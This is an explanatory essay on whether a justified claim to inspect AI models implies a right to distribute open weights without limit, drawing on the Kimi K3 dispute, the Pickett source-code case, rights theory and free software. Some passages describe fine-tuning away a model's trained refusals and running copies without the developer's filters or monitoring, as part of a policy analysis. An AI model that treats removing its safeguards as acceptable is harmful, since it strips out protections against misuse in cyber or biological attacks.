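# Whether a right to inspect AI models implies a right to distribute their capabilities without limit

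## What do "inspecting" a model and "spreading its capabilities" mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Once a developer publishes the weights, researchers anywhere can examine the model without asking permission. Anyone can also alter it, share it and, with enough computing power, run it. Defenders of publication often argue that outsiders should be able to find out what powerful AI systems do and whether their makers describe them honestly. Critics worry mostly about people running, altering and sharing the models. Whether a justified claim to examine a model implies a claim to distribute its abilities depends on how these activities are connected, which is partly a technical question.

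### Weights, running and fine-tuning

The systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on advanced AI. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training by feeding the network enormous numbers of examples and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. For a leading model, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and development costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

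Training a model produces a file of numbers. The file for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, holds 2.8 trillion numbers and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over half a byte per number.

Running a model means loading this file into a computer's memory, turning a request into numbers, and passing them through the layers to produce an answer. This doesn't change the weights. K3's file is far too large for an ordinary computer, so most people who want to run it will rent time from a company that hosts a copy. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 when its weights came out.

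Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Someone takes the finished weights and continues training on a smaller set of new examples, such as a collection of X-ray images, adjusting the weights until the model does better on that material. Most of the expense is in the original training, so people who could never afford to build a model can afford to change one. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples.

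Developers differ in how much of this they release. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that the developer controls, and outsiders use it through an app or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek V4, publish the weights. A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) gives OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 as examples. It also counts some models as fully open even though their developers withhold part of the data because they lack the rights to redistribute it. It lists no notable example of a developer that publishes the data or the code but keeps the weights.

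### Four things a person may do with a model

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, extended that definition to AI by listing four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share a system. Under this definition, a model is open source only if the developer publishes its weights, its training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Moonshot keeps to the distinction by describing K3 as "open weight" rather than open source.

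| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Through the developer's service, on its terms | On any computer large enough | On any computer large enough |
| Study | Outputs, plus whatever the developer reveals | Outputs and all internal values | Also the training data and code |
| Change | Only where the developer offers fine-tuning | Fine-tuning by anyone | Also retraining from the start, for those who can pay |
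| Share | No copy to pass on | Copies pass from hand to hand | Copies pass from hand to hand |

The four activities are easy to separate in the left-hand column. A person who chats with a closed model can use it and learn a little about it, but can't change it or give it to a friend. In the other two columns, a single download gives a person the means to do all four. A licence can still permit some of these activities and restrict others, but the downloaded model runs just as well for someone who ignores the licence. K3's licence, for example, requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above 20 million dollars over twelve months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

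With ordinary software, studying and using are easier to tell apart. A programmer writes source code as text that other programmers can read, and a computer translates it into a form that runs. Without running a messaging program, a reviewer can find the line that copies every message to an outside server. Zingg and colleagues centre their comparison on two points: people designed code for humans to read and edit, and translating it takes few resources and gives the same result every time.

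A neural network has no text of this kind behind it. OpenForum Europe, an organisation friendly to open source, concedes in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that AI models lack a "human-written form". K3's file contains 2.8 trillion numbers, with no line describing what the model will do with a message. Zingg and colleagues say, more carefully, that there is no clear link in meaning between the weights and the model's behaviour. Researchers can compute some statistics on the file without running the model, but they mostly study a model by running it on chosen inputs and observing its outputs and internal values. The weights they study are the same weights that run the model, so a researcher who has the file for study also has everything she needs to use it.

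Publishing a program's complete source code also gives away the program, because anyone who has the code can compile and run it. But a reviewer can learn a good deal about a program without having all of its code. A few printed pages of it are much more informative than the same amount of weights, from which a reviewer would learn almost nothing.

### Inspection and proliferation

Inspecting a model means examining it to learn how it works, what it can do and whether its developer's claims are true. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. To illustrate them, suppose a developer says that its model refuses to help write malicious software.

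With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests and see the outputs. For example, she might phrase a forbidden request in two hundred ways and count the refusals. Most outside evaluations today have this kind of access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. With these she could distinguish a nearly certain refusal from one that a small change of wording would have reversed. White-box access lets her see all the internals and fine-tune the model, so she can train the refusals away and measure what the model can do without them. These definitions don't specify who keeps the model file.

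The refusals in this example are one kind of safeguard, a measure that stops a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers also filter requests and answers, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them also gets the trained refusals, which are part of the weights, though Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo them. Filters and monitoring run separately on the developer's computers, so a person running her own copy can leave them out.

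A dual-use capability serves both protection and attack, and the standard example is finding flaws in software. Bengio and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google system that searches for unknown flaws and in 2025 reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one. Attackers would want the same ability. Inspection can establish that a model has it, but not how people will use it.

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to people whom nobody has selected and nobody can later stop from using it. A closed chatbot does not meet this definition even with hundreds of millions of users, because the company can still shut an account or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market on security grounds (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). It could do so because the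 models ran where Anthropic could switch them off. With an open-weight model, the most anyone can do is remove the file from the main download sites. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle to casual misuse, but it does not remove the copies people already have.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, the connection between inspecting AI models and distributing them became a public dispute in the United States. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in the middle of that month and promised to publish its weights. The model scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, although The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* also mentions an independent British test in which its cyberattack and defence abilities lagged far behind. Investors were alarmed. Officials in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, as Shepard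 (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, and Forlini reported that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models.

On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with an open letter. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot. The signatories argue that models anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run" let small firms and universities build on advanced AI and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that openness improves security, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open weights keep the market competitive. They acknowledge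 that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a released model is beyond its developer's control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they say prohibition is the wrong answer. They ask policymakers to fund shared computing power and data sets, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that White House adviser David Sacks and others suspected the company of using safety to protect its own closed models. Forlini was just as critical of the other side, pointing out that Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run and that companies building products on other people's models want those models to be cheap. These interests are a reason to check each side's arguments rather than dismiss them.

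Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. In a post on the company's site, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and Amodei called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop the people he fears, since an attacker is unlikely to be a legitimate company. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build models stronger than America's, a danger he thinks does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that do not reliably do what their makers intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this second respect because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw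 the weights, which the letter's signatories partly concede. He asks for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Amodei and the signatories have more in common than the quarrel suggested. Both oppose banning open-weight models as a class, and both accept that a release cannot be undone. Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition for at least some uses. On distillation, both want targeted legal remedies, although the signatories mainly want to defend the technique and Amodei mainly wants to stop its abuse.

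Amodei and the signatories disagree about two predictions. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears the opposite, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to organise. They also disagree about timing. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants models tested before release. If release is final, as both sides say, there is some reason to test first, because harm discovered afterwards can inform later decisions but cannot undo the release. However, Amodei does not say how capable a model must be to count as "sufficiently" capable, or what should happen to one that fails, and he admits that effective testing would have to be global and include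 China.

Neither text asserts a right. The signatories argue from benefits, and they do not claim that every model should be public regardless of what it can do. Still, a reader could infer an argument from their list of four verbs. People ought to be able to inspect these models, and the download that lets them do so also lets them modify and run the models, so they ought to be able to do those things too. The question is whether a justified claim to inspect an AI model implies that its developer, or anyone else who holds a copy, may distribute its capabilities without limit.

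"Without limit" is a much stronger claim than "widely" because it allows no conditions or exceptions. A model can reach many people and still come with conditions, such as a test before release or a licence like K3's. A developer can also publish nearly everything it makes while withholding the one model that would help with a pandemic virus.

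## Who has a claim to inspect a model, and on what grounds?

A researcher who has downloaded Kimi K3 may examine it as closely as she likes, because nobody is entitled to stop her. People might call this a right to inspect, but she could not have demanded the weights if Moonshot had kept them to itself, and the company still doesn't have to answer her questions. A criminal defendant, however, can sometimes make someone hand over a program that its owner has kept secret.

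### Claims and liberties

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated these two kinds of right in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). A person has a liberty to do something when she has no duty not to do it. She has a claim-right when somebody else has a duty to her. The researcher with her download has a liberty, and the defendant has a claim-right. Every claim-right comes with a duty, so anyone who asserts a claim-right to inspect a model should be able to say who has to open it, to whom, and how much of it. Hohfeld also described powers, which are abilities to change people's duties. A judge who orders a company to disclose its code uses a power, because her order creates a duty the company did not have before.

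Outside researchers mostly study closed models with the owner's permission, which is weaker than a claim. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets researchers query a company's system without seeing the rest of it. In the deployments Beers and Toner knew of, the owner could reject any query. They suggest legislation as a backstop, which would give researchers a claim by making owners comply with important research they would rather refuse.

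A person might have a claim to inspect a model on at least five grounds: it was used to judge her, it produced evidence against her, it affects the public she belongs to, its maker published scientific claims about it, or she depends on it.

### Reasons for the person judged

Suppose a bank uses a model to reject a loan application and tells the applicant only that her score was too low. She can't tell whether to correct a mistake in her file, pay off a debt, complain of discrimination or give up. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people explanations because people have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and advance them within the institution. The applicant needs to know how the bank makes loan decisions so that she can plan, and she needs to know how it reached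 its decision in her case if she is to object.

Her claim is against the bank, which may have bought the model from someone else. She has a claim to reasons she can use, and a copy of the model's weights would not give her those.

However, there may be no usable reasons. A neural network's score may depend on thousands of small influences, and the three reasons in the bank's letter may be a plausible story fitted to the score afterwards. One reply is that a bank shouldn't use a model whose decisions it can't explain. But this could hurt applicants too, if that model makes fewer mistakes than an explainable one. A more modest reply is that somebody should check the reasons. This doesn't require giving the applicant access to the model, because an independent examiner could change one entry at a time on a set of test applications and see whether the scores move as the bank's letters imply.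 She could do this with black-box access, though looking at the internals might reveal influences she hadn't thought to test.

### Testing the evidence: *State v. Pickett*

An accused person has a stronger ground, because he may be imprisoned on the basis of a program's output. On 16 April 2017, two men fired handguns at a group of people in Jersey City, New Jersey, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police chased and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara, and found two guns and a ski mask along the routes the men had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the guns were not good enough for that method, so the State sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh.

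The company's program, TrueAllele, analyses mixed or tiny DNA samples. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the sample is explained by the suspect having contributed to it than by some unrelated person having done so. TrueAllele linked Pickett to one of the guns and found no link to Ferrara.

No court in New Jersey had yet ruled on TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists in the relevant fields generally accepted its methods. Mark Perlin, co-founder of Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, about 170,000 lines of it, and for the records of its development. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert read the code on an isolated computer, under video surveillance, taking notes by hand. The expert would automatically owe a million dollars for any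 breach of these terms. Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the code. The judge refused the defence's request in June 2020, noting that the State was willing to let an expert view the code at the prosecutor's office.

In February 2021, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed the trial judge's decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*. It held that when the State relies on an expert who uses novel software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the source code and related documents, such as bug reports and change logs, under an appropriate protective order. A trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, and anything unusual about the case.

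Pickett had shown such a need. Cybergenetics and police laboratories had carried out 36 studies of TrueAllele's reliability, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those seven and had advised on the other. None of the studies examined whether the code correctly implemented its intended method. The judges also worried that a likelihood ratio is hard to check from outside. A laboratory can compare a breathalyser reading with a blood test, but there is no true likelihood ratio to compare TrueAllele's with. They accepted the defence expert's argument that he had to run the code as well as read it.

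The trial court, the Superior Court of New Jersey, then set the terms in its *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets*, which Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Source Code* dates to 1 March 2021. Recipients could use the protected material only for this case. Outside lawyers, experts and support staff could see source code if they needed it for the case and had signed an undertaking. Nobody who worked, or had worked, for a competitor could serve as an expert. The duty of secrecy also covered copies, excerpts and summaries, and would last after the case ended unless the owner or a court lifted it.

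The State asked New Jersey's Supreme Court to hear an appeal, and that court granted a stay on 4 March. Meanwhile, a federal court had followed the New Jersey ruling in the case of Lafon Ellis, a Pittsburgh man whom TrueAllele had linked to a handgun. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) quoted the opinion and also ordered the code to be produced under a protective order. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), the defence teams in both cases were first offered a read-only iPad with pen and paper, but later won an electronic copy that they could run and test.

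These rulings were unusual. The Appellate Division counted eighteen courts that had refused such requests, but it gave those decisions little weight because they relied largely on Perlin's testimony and the company's studies. Cybergenetics now says it has provided the code to defendants under suitable protective orders.

Pickett's claim depended on the State's choice to use the TrueAllele evidence. If the prosecutors had dropped it, this ground would not have entitled him to see any of the code. The Attorney General of New Jersey's *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae* objected that within a month defence lawyers were citing the ruling to request software unrelated to DNA, and urged the Supreme Court to confine the ruling to TrueAllele. The defence lawyers had a point, since an accused person's interest in testing the evidence doesn't depend on its being DNA.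 But they would still have had to show why the code mattered in their own cases.

### Is reading the code any use?

The Attorney General mainly objected that people find errors in DNA software by testing it. The brief relies on an account by the makers of STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. Of fourteen coding errors in STRmix, three came to light when users got strange results, and the other eleven when the makers calculated intermediate results a second way. Outsiders had inspected the code three times without finding an error that affected its performance. The makers have an interest in this account, but the Appellate Division had accepted that testing first revealed the STRmix errors.

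The judges gave more weight to FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. FST had passed several validation studies, but after a federal judge ordered access to its code in 2016, a defence expert found that it dropped some data from its calculation without notifying the user, and so tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, an expert who had testified about TrueAllele in another case asks why anyone should read code for ten years when they could test the software. He ran five publicly available programs on DNA data from a gun. All five connected the gun to the defendant, but their match statistics ranged from about 1,700 to about 17 trillion. He points out that the two most powerful programs gave figures in the trillions, as TrueAllele had. However, comparing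 outputs doesn't explain why the highest figure is ten billion times the lowest. To find that out, someone has to study how the programs work.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue more generally that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. It is insufficient because even an expert can't always tell from the code what a program will do, and the code alone doesn't prove that an agency used that version in a given case. Disclosure may also do harm, for example by showing tax cheats how to avoid an audit.

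"Accountable Algorithms" argues that disclosing an agency's decision rule is often unnecessary because cryptography offers another way to check that the agency follows it. Before making any decisions, the agency publishes a commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the rule without revealing it. With each decision, it publishes a proof that the committed rule, applied to this person's data, gave this result. Anyone can check the proof without learning the rule, and a court can later order the agency to reveal the rule.

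This would help a defendant who suspected that a laboratory had altered its program for his case, but it would not have been enough to expose the fault in FST. If the medical examiner had committed to the faulty program, the proofs would have shown, correctly, that it had applied the same program to everyone. An agency can also prove that its rule has a particular property, such as ignoring an applicant's race, but somebody has to think of the property first, and nobody outside had known to look for the fault that the FST expert found.

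*Accountable Algorithms* gives good reason to doubt that publishing code is enough, but less reason to think experts can work without the code. The doubt is more serious for neural networks because nobody can read their weights as code. An expert has to run the model, as Pickett's expert needed to run TrueAllele.

### Oversight by the public

Companies that develop AI make choices that affect many people who are not their customers and have no say in those choices. To hold these companies to account, the public needs to know what they are doing. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) therefore scored ten developers on a hundred kinds of information that they could publish. The average score was 37 out of 100. Meta scored highest, with 54 for Llama 2, whose weights it had released. None of the developers disclosed which economic sectors or regions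 their models affected.

Many of the hundred items concern where the training data came from, who did the labour, how many people use the model and how someone it has harmed can seek redress. The answers are in a company's records, so inspecting the model's weights would not reveal them.

Some campaigners want access to the code itself, as well as information about companies. In the Ellis case, the civil-liberties groups EFF and ACLU (2020) argued that the public's constitutional right to oversee criminal trials covers the software that produces the evidence, and that any protective order must be narrow because it restricts this right. Their argument gives everyone a claim to the code, including people with no connection to the case. The federal court still issued a protective order. In the FST case, the judge eventually lifted the protective order in that case, and the news organisation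 ProPublica obtained and published the code.

The case against giving everyone access is that much of the relevant material is properly confidential and means little to people without training. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes both points and proposes that independent auditors examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions. Investors already rely on financial auditors in this way, without reading a company's ledgers themselves. The public then has to trust the auditors, who may depend on fees from the companies they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also recommends that they examine training processes, governance records and the company's internal use of its models, as well as the model itself.

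Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can do many different tasks. The Commission may do this to check whether a developer is obeying the Act, if the documents it has already requested are not enough, or to investigate EU-wide risks from the most capable models, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

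For these purposes it may request access through a programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights, but its reference to other technical means is broad enough that it might include white-box access to them. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. The Act requires it to protect any trade secrets it learns in its work.

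In Hohfeld's terms this is a power, because the Commission's request creates the duty. The article doesn't give individual citizens a claim to see a model, so they have to rely on the Commission to use its power on their behalf and tell them what they need to know.

### Scientists and users

Scientists are supposed to let others check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues point out that OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its 2023 technical report, so outsiders had to take much of the report on trust. Similarly, seven studies of TrueAllele had passed peer review, but according to the Appellate Division, the prosecutor in Pickett's case conceded that nobody independent had ever examined or tested its code.

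A company doesn't obviously wrong anyone, though, by keeping its evidence to itself, since other scientists can decline to believe its claims and journals can decline to publish them. If it asks people to accept a claim as science, it ought to let competent critics test that claim, but this ground for inspection doesn't apply if it merely sells a product. How much access critics need depends on the claim. To check a benchmark score, they need to query the version of the model that produced it. They need white-box access to check a claim about what happens inside the model, and records that the weights don't contain to check a claim about training.

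The last ground is dependence. A clinic that uses a model to decide which patients to see first has good reason to want to know how it fails. The free software movement holds that all users should be free to study the programs they run. But people who depend on aircraft and medicines have no claim to the designs, though they are entitled to have somebody competent check them. The Markup notes that the software in aircraft and medical equipment has to pass independent validation.

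This comparison helps AI companies only if someone inspects their products too. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or the food supply. Where there is no reliable inspector, a user has a better case for inspecting the model herself or sending an expert. The clinic can also insist on an inspection before it signs a contract, but its patients lack that bargaining power and need someone to inspect the model for them. Black-box access is usually enough for a user to test a model on her own tasks, provided the supplier tells her when the model changes.

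| Ground | Who holds the claim, and against whom | What it is a claim to see | Depth of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system judged a person | That person, against the institution that made the decision | The reasons, in a form she can use | None for her; black-box or deeper for an examiner who checks the reasons |
| The system produced evidence | The defendant, against the prosecution | The software behind the evidence and the records of its development | Full internals and a copy to run, on the court's terms |
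| The system affects the public | The public, mainly through regulators and auditors, against the developer | Safety claims, company practices, and facts about data and use | Published findings for the public; up to white-box for those who inspect on its behalf |
| The developer made scientific claims | Competent critics, against whoever made the claim | The evidence for that claim | From black-box to white-box with training records, depending on the claim |
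| A user depends on the system | The user, against the supplier | Whether the system works as promised on her tasks | Black-box, with deeper access for an independent expert |

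## Does a right to inspect include a right to hold and pass on copies?

Corey Pickett had a good claim to a working copy of the program that produced the evidence against him, but his expert could use that copy only for his case. To show that anyone may hold any model and pass it on, a defender of unlimited distribution has to turn claims like Pickett's into one that belongs to everybody and comes without conditions. The argument might run like this:

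1. People have a right to inspect AI models.
2. Inspecting a model requires its weights.
3. Everyone holds the right to inspect.
4. So everyone may have the weights.
5. Whoever has the weights may use them and pass them on.
6. So everyone may use any model and pass it on to anyone.

### Testing the steps

The argument depends on people having a moral or legal claim-right to inspect, one that imposes a duty on others. If they had only a liberty to inspect, no developer would owe anyone a copy of a closed model.

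The right to inspect also has to belong to everyone. Most of the claims in the previous section belong to particular people, such as a rejected applicant or a defendant. The public does have a claim that somebody competent examines powerful models and reports honestly, but that doesn't give each member of the public a claim to examine them herself. Similarly, everyone who eats in a restaurant has a claim that somebody checks the kitchen, but it doesn't follow that every diner may inspect it. This is a conceptual point, so no discovery about AI could make the individual claim follow from the public one. Someone who thinks each person has a claim to inspect for herself has to argue for it separately.

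Whether inspection requires the weights is an empirical question that depends on what the inspector wants to know and which tools exist. "Requires" could also mean either that she must be able to use the weights or that she must have her own copy. To study a model's internal values, she needs the weights to be running on some computer. She may not need to own the computer or take the file home, just as an astronomer can book time on a telescope she doesn't own.

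Having a model's weights does not imply permission to use them or pass them on. Someone with the file can run it, alter it and send it to a friend, but whether she may do so depends on the law, the licence and what she promised when she got it. Pickett's expert could have run TrueAllele on other people's DNA, but the court's order forbade it.

A defender could reply that this distinction won't matter in practice, because once everyone has the weights, nobody can police what millions of people do with them, and the weights will spread regardless of the licence. This is probably true, but predicting that people will share the weights doesn't give them permission to. It also gives the other side an argument. If a developer can hand over weights on enforceable conditions, a right to have them doesn't bring a right to pass them on. If she can't, giving everyone the weights has all the consequences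 of unlimited distribution, and we have to count those when we decide whether everyone has a right to the weights.

### Rights to what other rights need

The argument above resembles one that philosophers have used to defend rights to food and physical safety. In *Basic Rights* (1980), the American philosopher Henry Shue argued that people can't enjoy any right without security and subsistence. On Shue's view, citizens don't really enjoy a right to hold public meetings if their government recognises the right but lets gangs beat up anyone who attends. He reasoned that if everyone has a right to something, and other things are necessary for enjoying it as a right, then everyone also has a right to those other things.

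In *Linkage Arguments For and Against Rights* (2021), the philosopher James Nickel calls arguments of this form linkage arguments. They begin with a right that the audience already accepts, such as the right to vote, and claim that people can't fully realise it without another, more controversial right, such as the right to subsistence. Anyone who wants an end has a strong reason to want the necessary means, so anyone who accepts the first right has a strong reason to accept the second.

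The case for a right to hold a model's weights depends on how much inspectors need them. Nickel holds that we have a very strong reason to recognise a right to a means that is indispensable, but only a good reason, more easily outweighed by other considerations, when the means is merely very useful. Suppose outsiders could do most of the inspections they have a claim to without holding the weights, but more slowly and with more paperwork. Holding the weights would then be useful rather than indispensable, and the case for a right to them would be weaker.

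Nickel also notices that people who dislike the conclusion of a linkage argument often reply by narrowing the right it started from. A developer might say that the right to inspect is only a right to read its test results, which requires no access to the model. Its critics can cheat in the other direction by defining inspection so broadly that only a private copy will do. The best way to decide what the right covers is to ask why people have it. A scientist checking a claim about what happens inside a model needs access to its internals, whereas a rejected loan applicant needs reasons she can use.

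The same test limits what people may do with a means once they have it. If I can reach my house only by crossing your field, I may have a right of way, but that doesn't entitle me to hold a market there. An inspector may need to run a model thousands of times, or to fine-tune it to see what it can do without its trained refusals, but she doesn't need to sell access to it. Shue's example of security also shows that a person can have a claim to a means without possessing it. People at a public meeting need protection, and the police can provide it without giving each of them a weapon.

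Inspection sometimes requires sharing a model. A second inspector may need the same model to check the first one's results, and scientists may need it years later. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) argue that social scientists should start with small, open models because replicating a finding requires reliably repeating the task the model performed. A company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't change a copy on a university's computers. This is a good reason for scientists to have some open models and share them with one another, but it doesn't show that every developer must publish its most capable model, because scientists can choose a different one.

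Linkage arguments can also count against a right. Nickel thinks we have a strong reason to reject or narrow a right if realising it severely and frequently interferes with another that is better established. If publishing a model would help people attack hospitals' computers or make a dangerous virus, a right to have its weights would conflict with security, which Shue considers necessary for every other right. Anyone who uses a linkage argument to defend a right to the weights must also consider this argument against it, though how much danger publication adds is an empirical question.

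Human-rights lawyers sometimes say that rights are indivisible, and someone defending a right to distribute models might say this about inspecting and distributing them. In *Indivisibility and Linkage Arguments*, a reply to the philosopher Pablo Gilabert, Nickel reserves the word "indivisible" for rights that are each indispensable to the other. Inspecting and distributing don't meet this standard because people pass models around every day without examining them. *The Indivisibility of Human Rights* (2017) instead proposes that rights are indivisible if a commitment to one entails a commitment to the other. Under that standard, neither right has to be necessary in practice for the other, but a defender would still have to explain why someone who supports inspection is committed to distribution.

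One possible explanation is that the same value supports both rights. Nickel calls this a shared grounds argument. Unlike a linkage argument, it does not require either right to be a means to the other. The free software movement argues in roughly this way.

### Why free software joins study to sharing

The GNU Project, which develops free software, says a program's users must have four freedoms. *What is Free Software?* lists these as the freedom to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute their own modified versions.

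The GNU Project defends all four freedoms because it thinks users should control their software. If they don't, it argues, the developer controls them through the program, and that power is unjust. Suppose a user reads the source code of a messaging program and finds a line that copies her messages to an outside server. If she may only study the code, she knows that someone is spying on her. If she may also change it, she can delete the line and run the corrected version. Her neighbours can't program, so they benefit from her fix only if she is also free to pass it on.

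Copying software costs almost nothing, and the GNU Project uses this to argue for sharing. Its philosophy page contrasts software with chairs, sandwiches and gasoline because people can easily copy and change software, and argues that users as well as developers should be free to do both.

But even this movement grants its four freedoms only to people who have obtained a copy of a program, and doesn't claim that everyone is entitled to one. A programmer may change a program and use her version privately without telling anyone it exists. The GNU Project also accepts that software developers can't override export controls, although it says they must refuse to write such controls into their licences. The movement is mainly concerned with developers' power over users. Someone could accept all four freedoms and still think that a laboratory should never release a particular model, or that a government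 should be able to prevent its release.

The Open Source Initiative derived its AI definition from these freedoms, which it expects to bring autonomy, transparency, frictionless reuse and collaborative improvement. Anyone who wants all of these benefits has good reason to keep the freedoms together. But inspection mainly serves transparency, and a person can support it as a way to hold companies to account without accepting that everyone should be able to reuse the model.

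The definition itself separates studying from sharing in its rules on training data. Developers don't have to publish data that they can't share, such as private medical records, but they must describe all the data in detail, including where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. Outsiders can learn a good deal about the records without receiving them. The exception doesn't carry over directly to weights, because nobody yet knows how to summarise what they do, and a description would therefore be much less informative. Still, the exception shows that the Open Source Initiative will accept some study without sharing when sharing would harm other people.

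### Taking the freedoms apart in AI

The GNU Project defines source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes. With ordinary software, this is also the best form for reading, because a programmer has to understand a passage before she can sensibly change it. A developer who gives people what they need to change a program therefore also gives them what they need to study it. But people can fine-tune a model's weights without being able to read them, so giving people what they need to change a model doesn't necessarily give them what they need to study it.

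In *Open-Access AI* (2024), the engineer Parth Nobel and the law professors Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma argue that sharing weights also achieves less than sharing source code. Open-source programmers send corrections back to the original project or develop its code in a new direction, as Apple did when it built Darwin, the system underneath macOS, from code that others had written. People who have only a model's weights can fine-tune it, but without the training data they can't rebuild it with a different design or trace a flaw to its source. They may also have to redo their changes when the developer releases a better version. This objection doesn't apply to fully open models, and fine-tuning is still valuable to a small company that could never train its own model.

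*Untangling AI Openness* (2026), by the same three authors, develops the point into a general argument for unbundling. It lists eight parts of an AI system: computing power, data, source code, weights, the hidden instructions that a company adds to users' requests, operational controls and records, applications, and the people who build the system. A developer can open each part to a different degree. Nobel and colleagues argue that openness has no value in itself, so we should ask which part to open, how far, and for what purpose.

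They illustrate this with a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair as she crosses a street at night. Investigators would learn from the training data whether the developer had included enough night scenes and enough people like her. The weights could help experts find out whether the system gives some pedestrians less priority. The car's logs might show whether it failed to detect her, mistook her for a shadow or braked too late. If the developer had published only the weights, anyone could run the model, but the investigators would still lack the logs.

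Nobel and colleagues distinguish between the parts of a system, whereas the argument from inspection to distribution concerns what people do with it, but the same reasoning applies to both. Software licences already separate reading from sharing. Under the "source-available" licences that Nobel and colleagues describe, anyone can read the code but may need the owner's permission to modify, redistribute or sell it. They think these licences preserve the trust that comes from letting outsiders look, but lose the collaboration that made open source successful.

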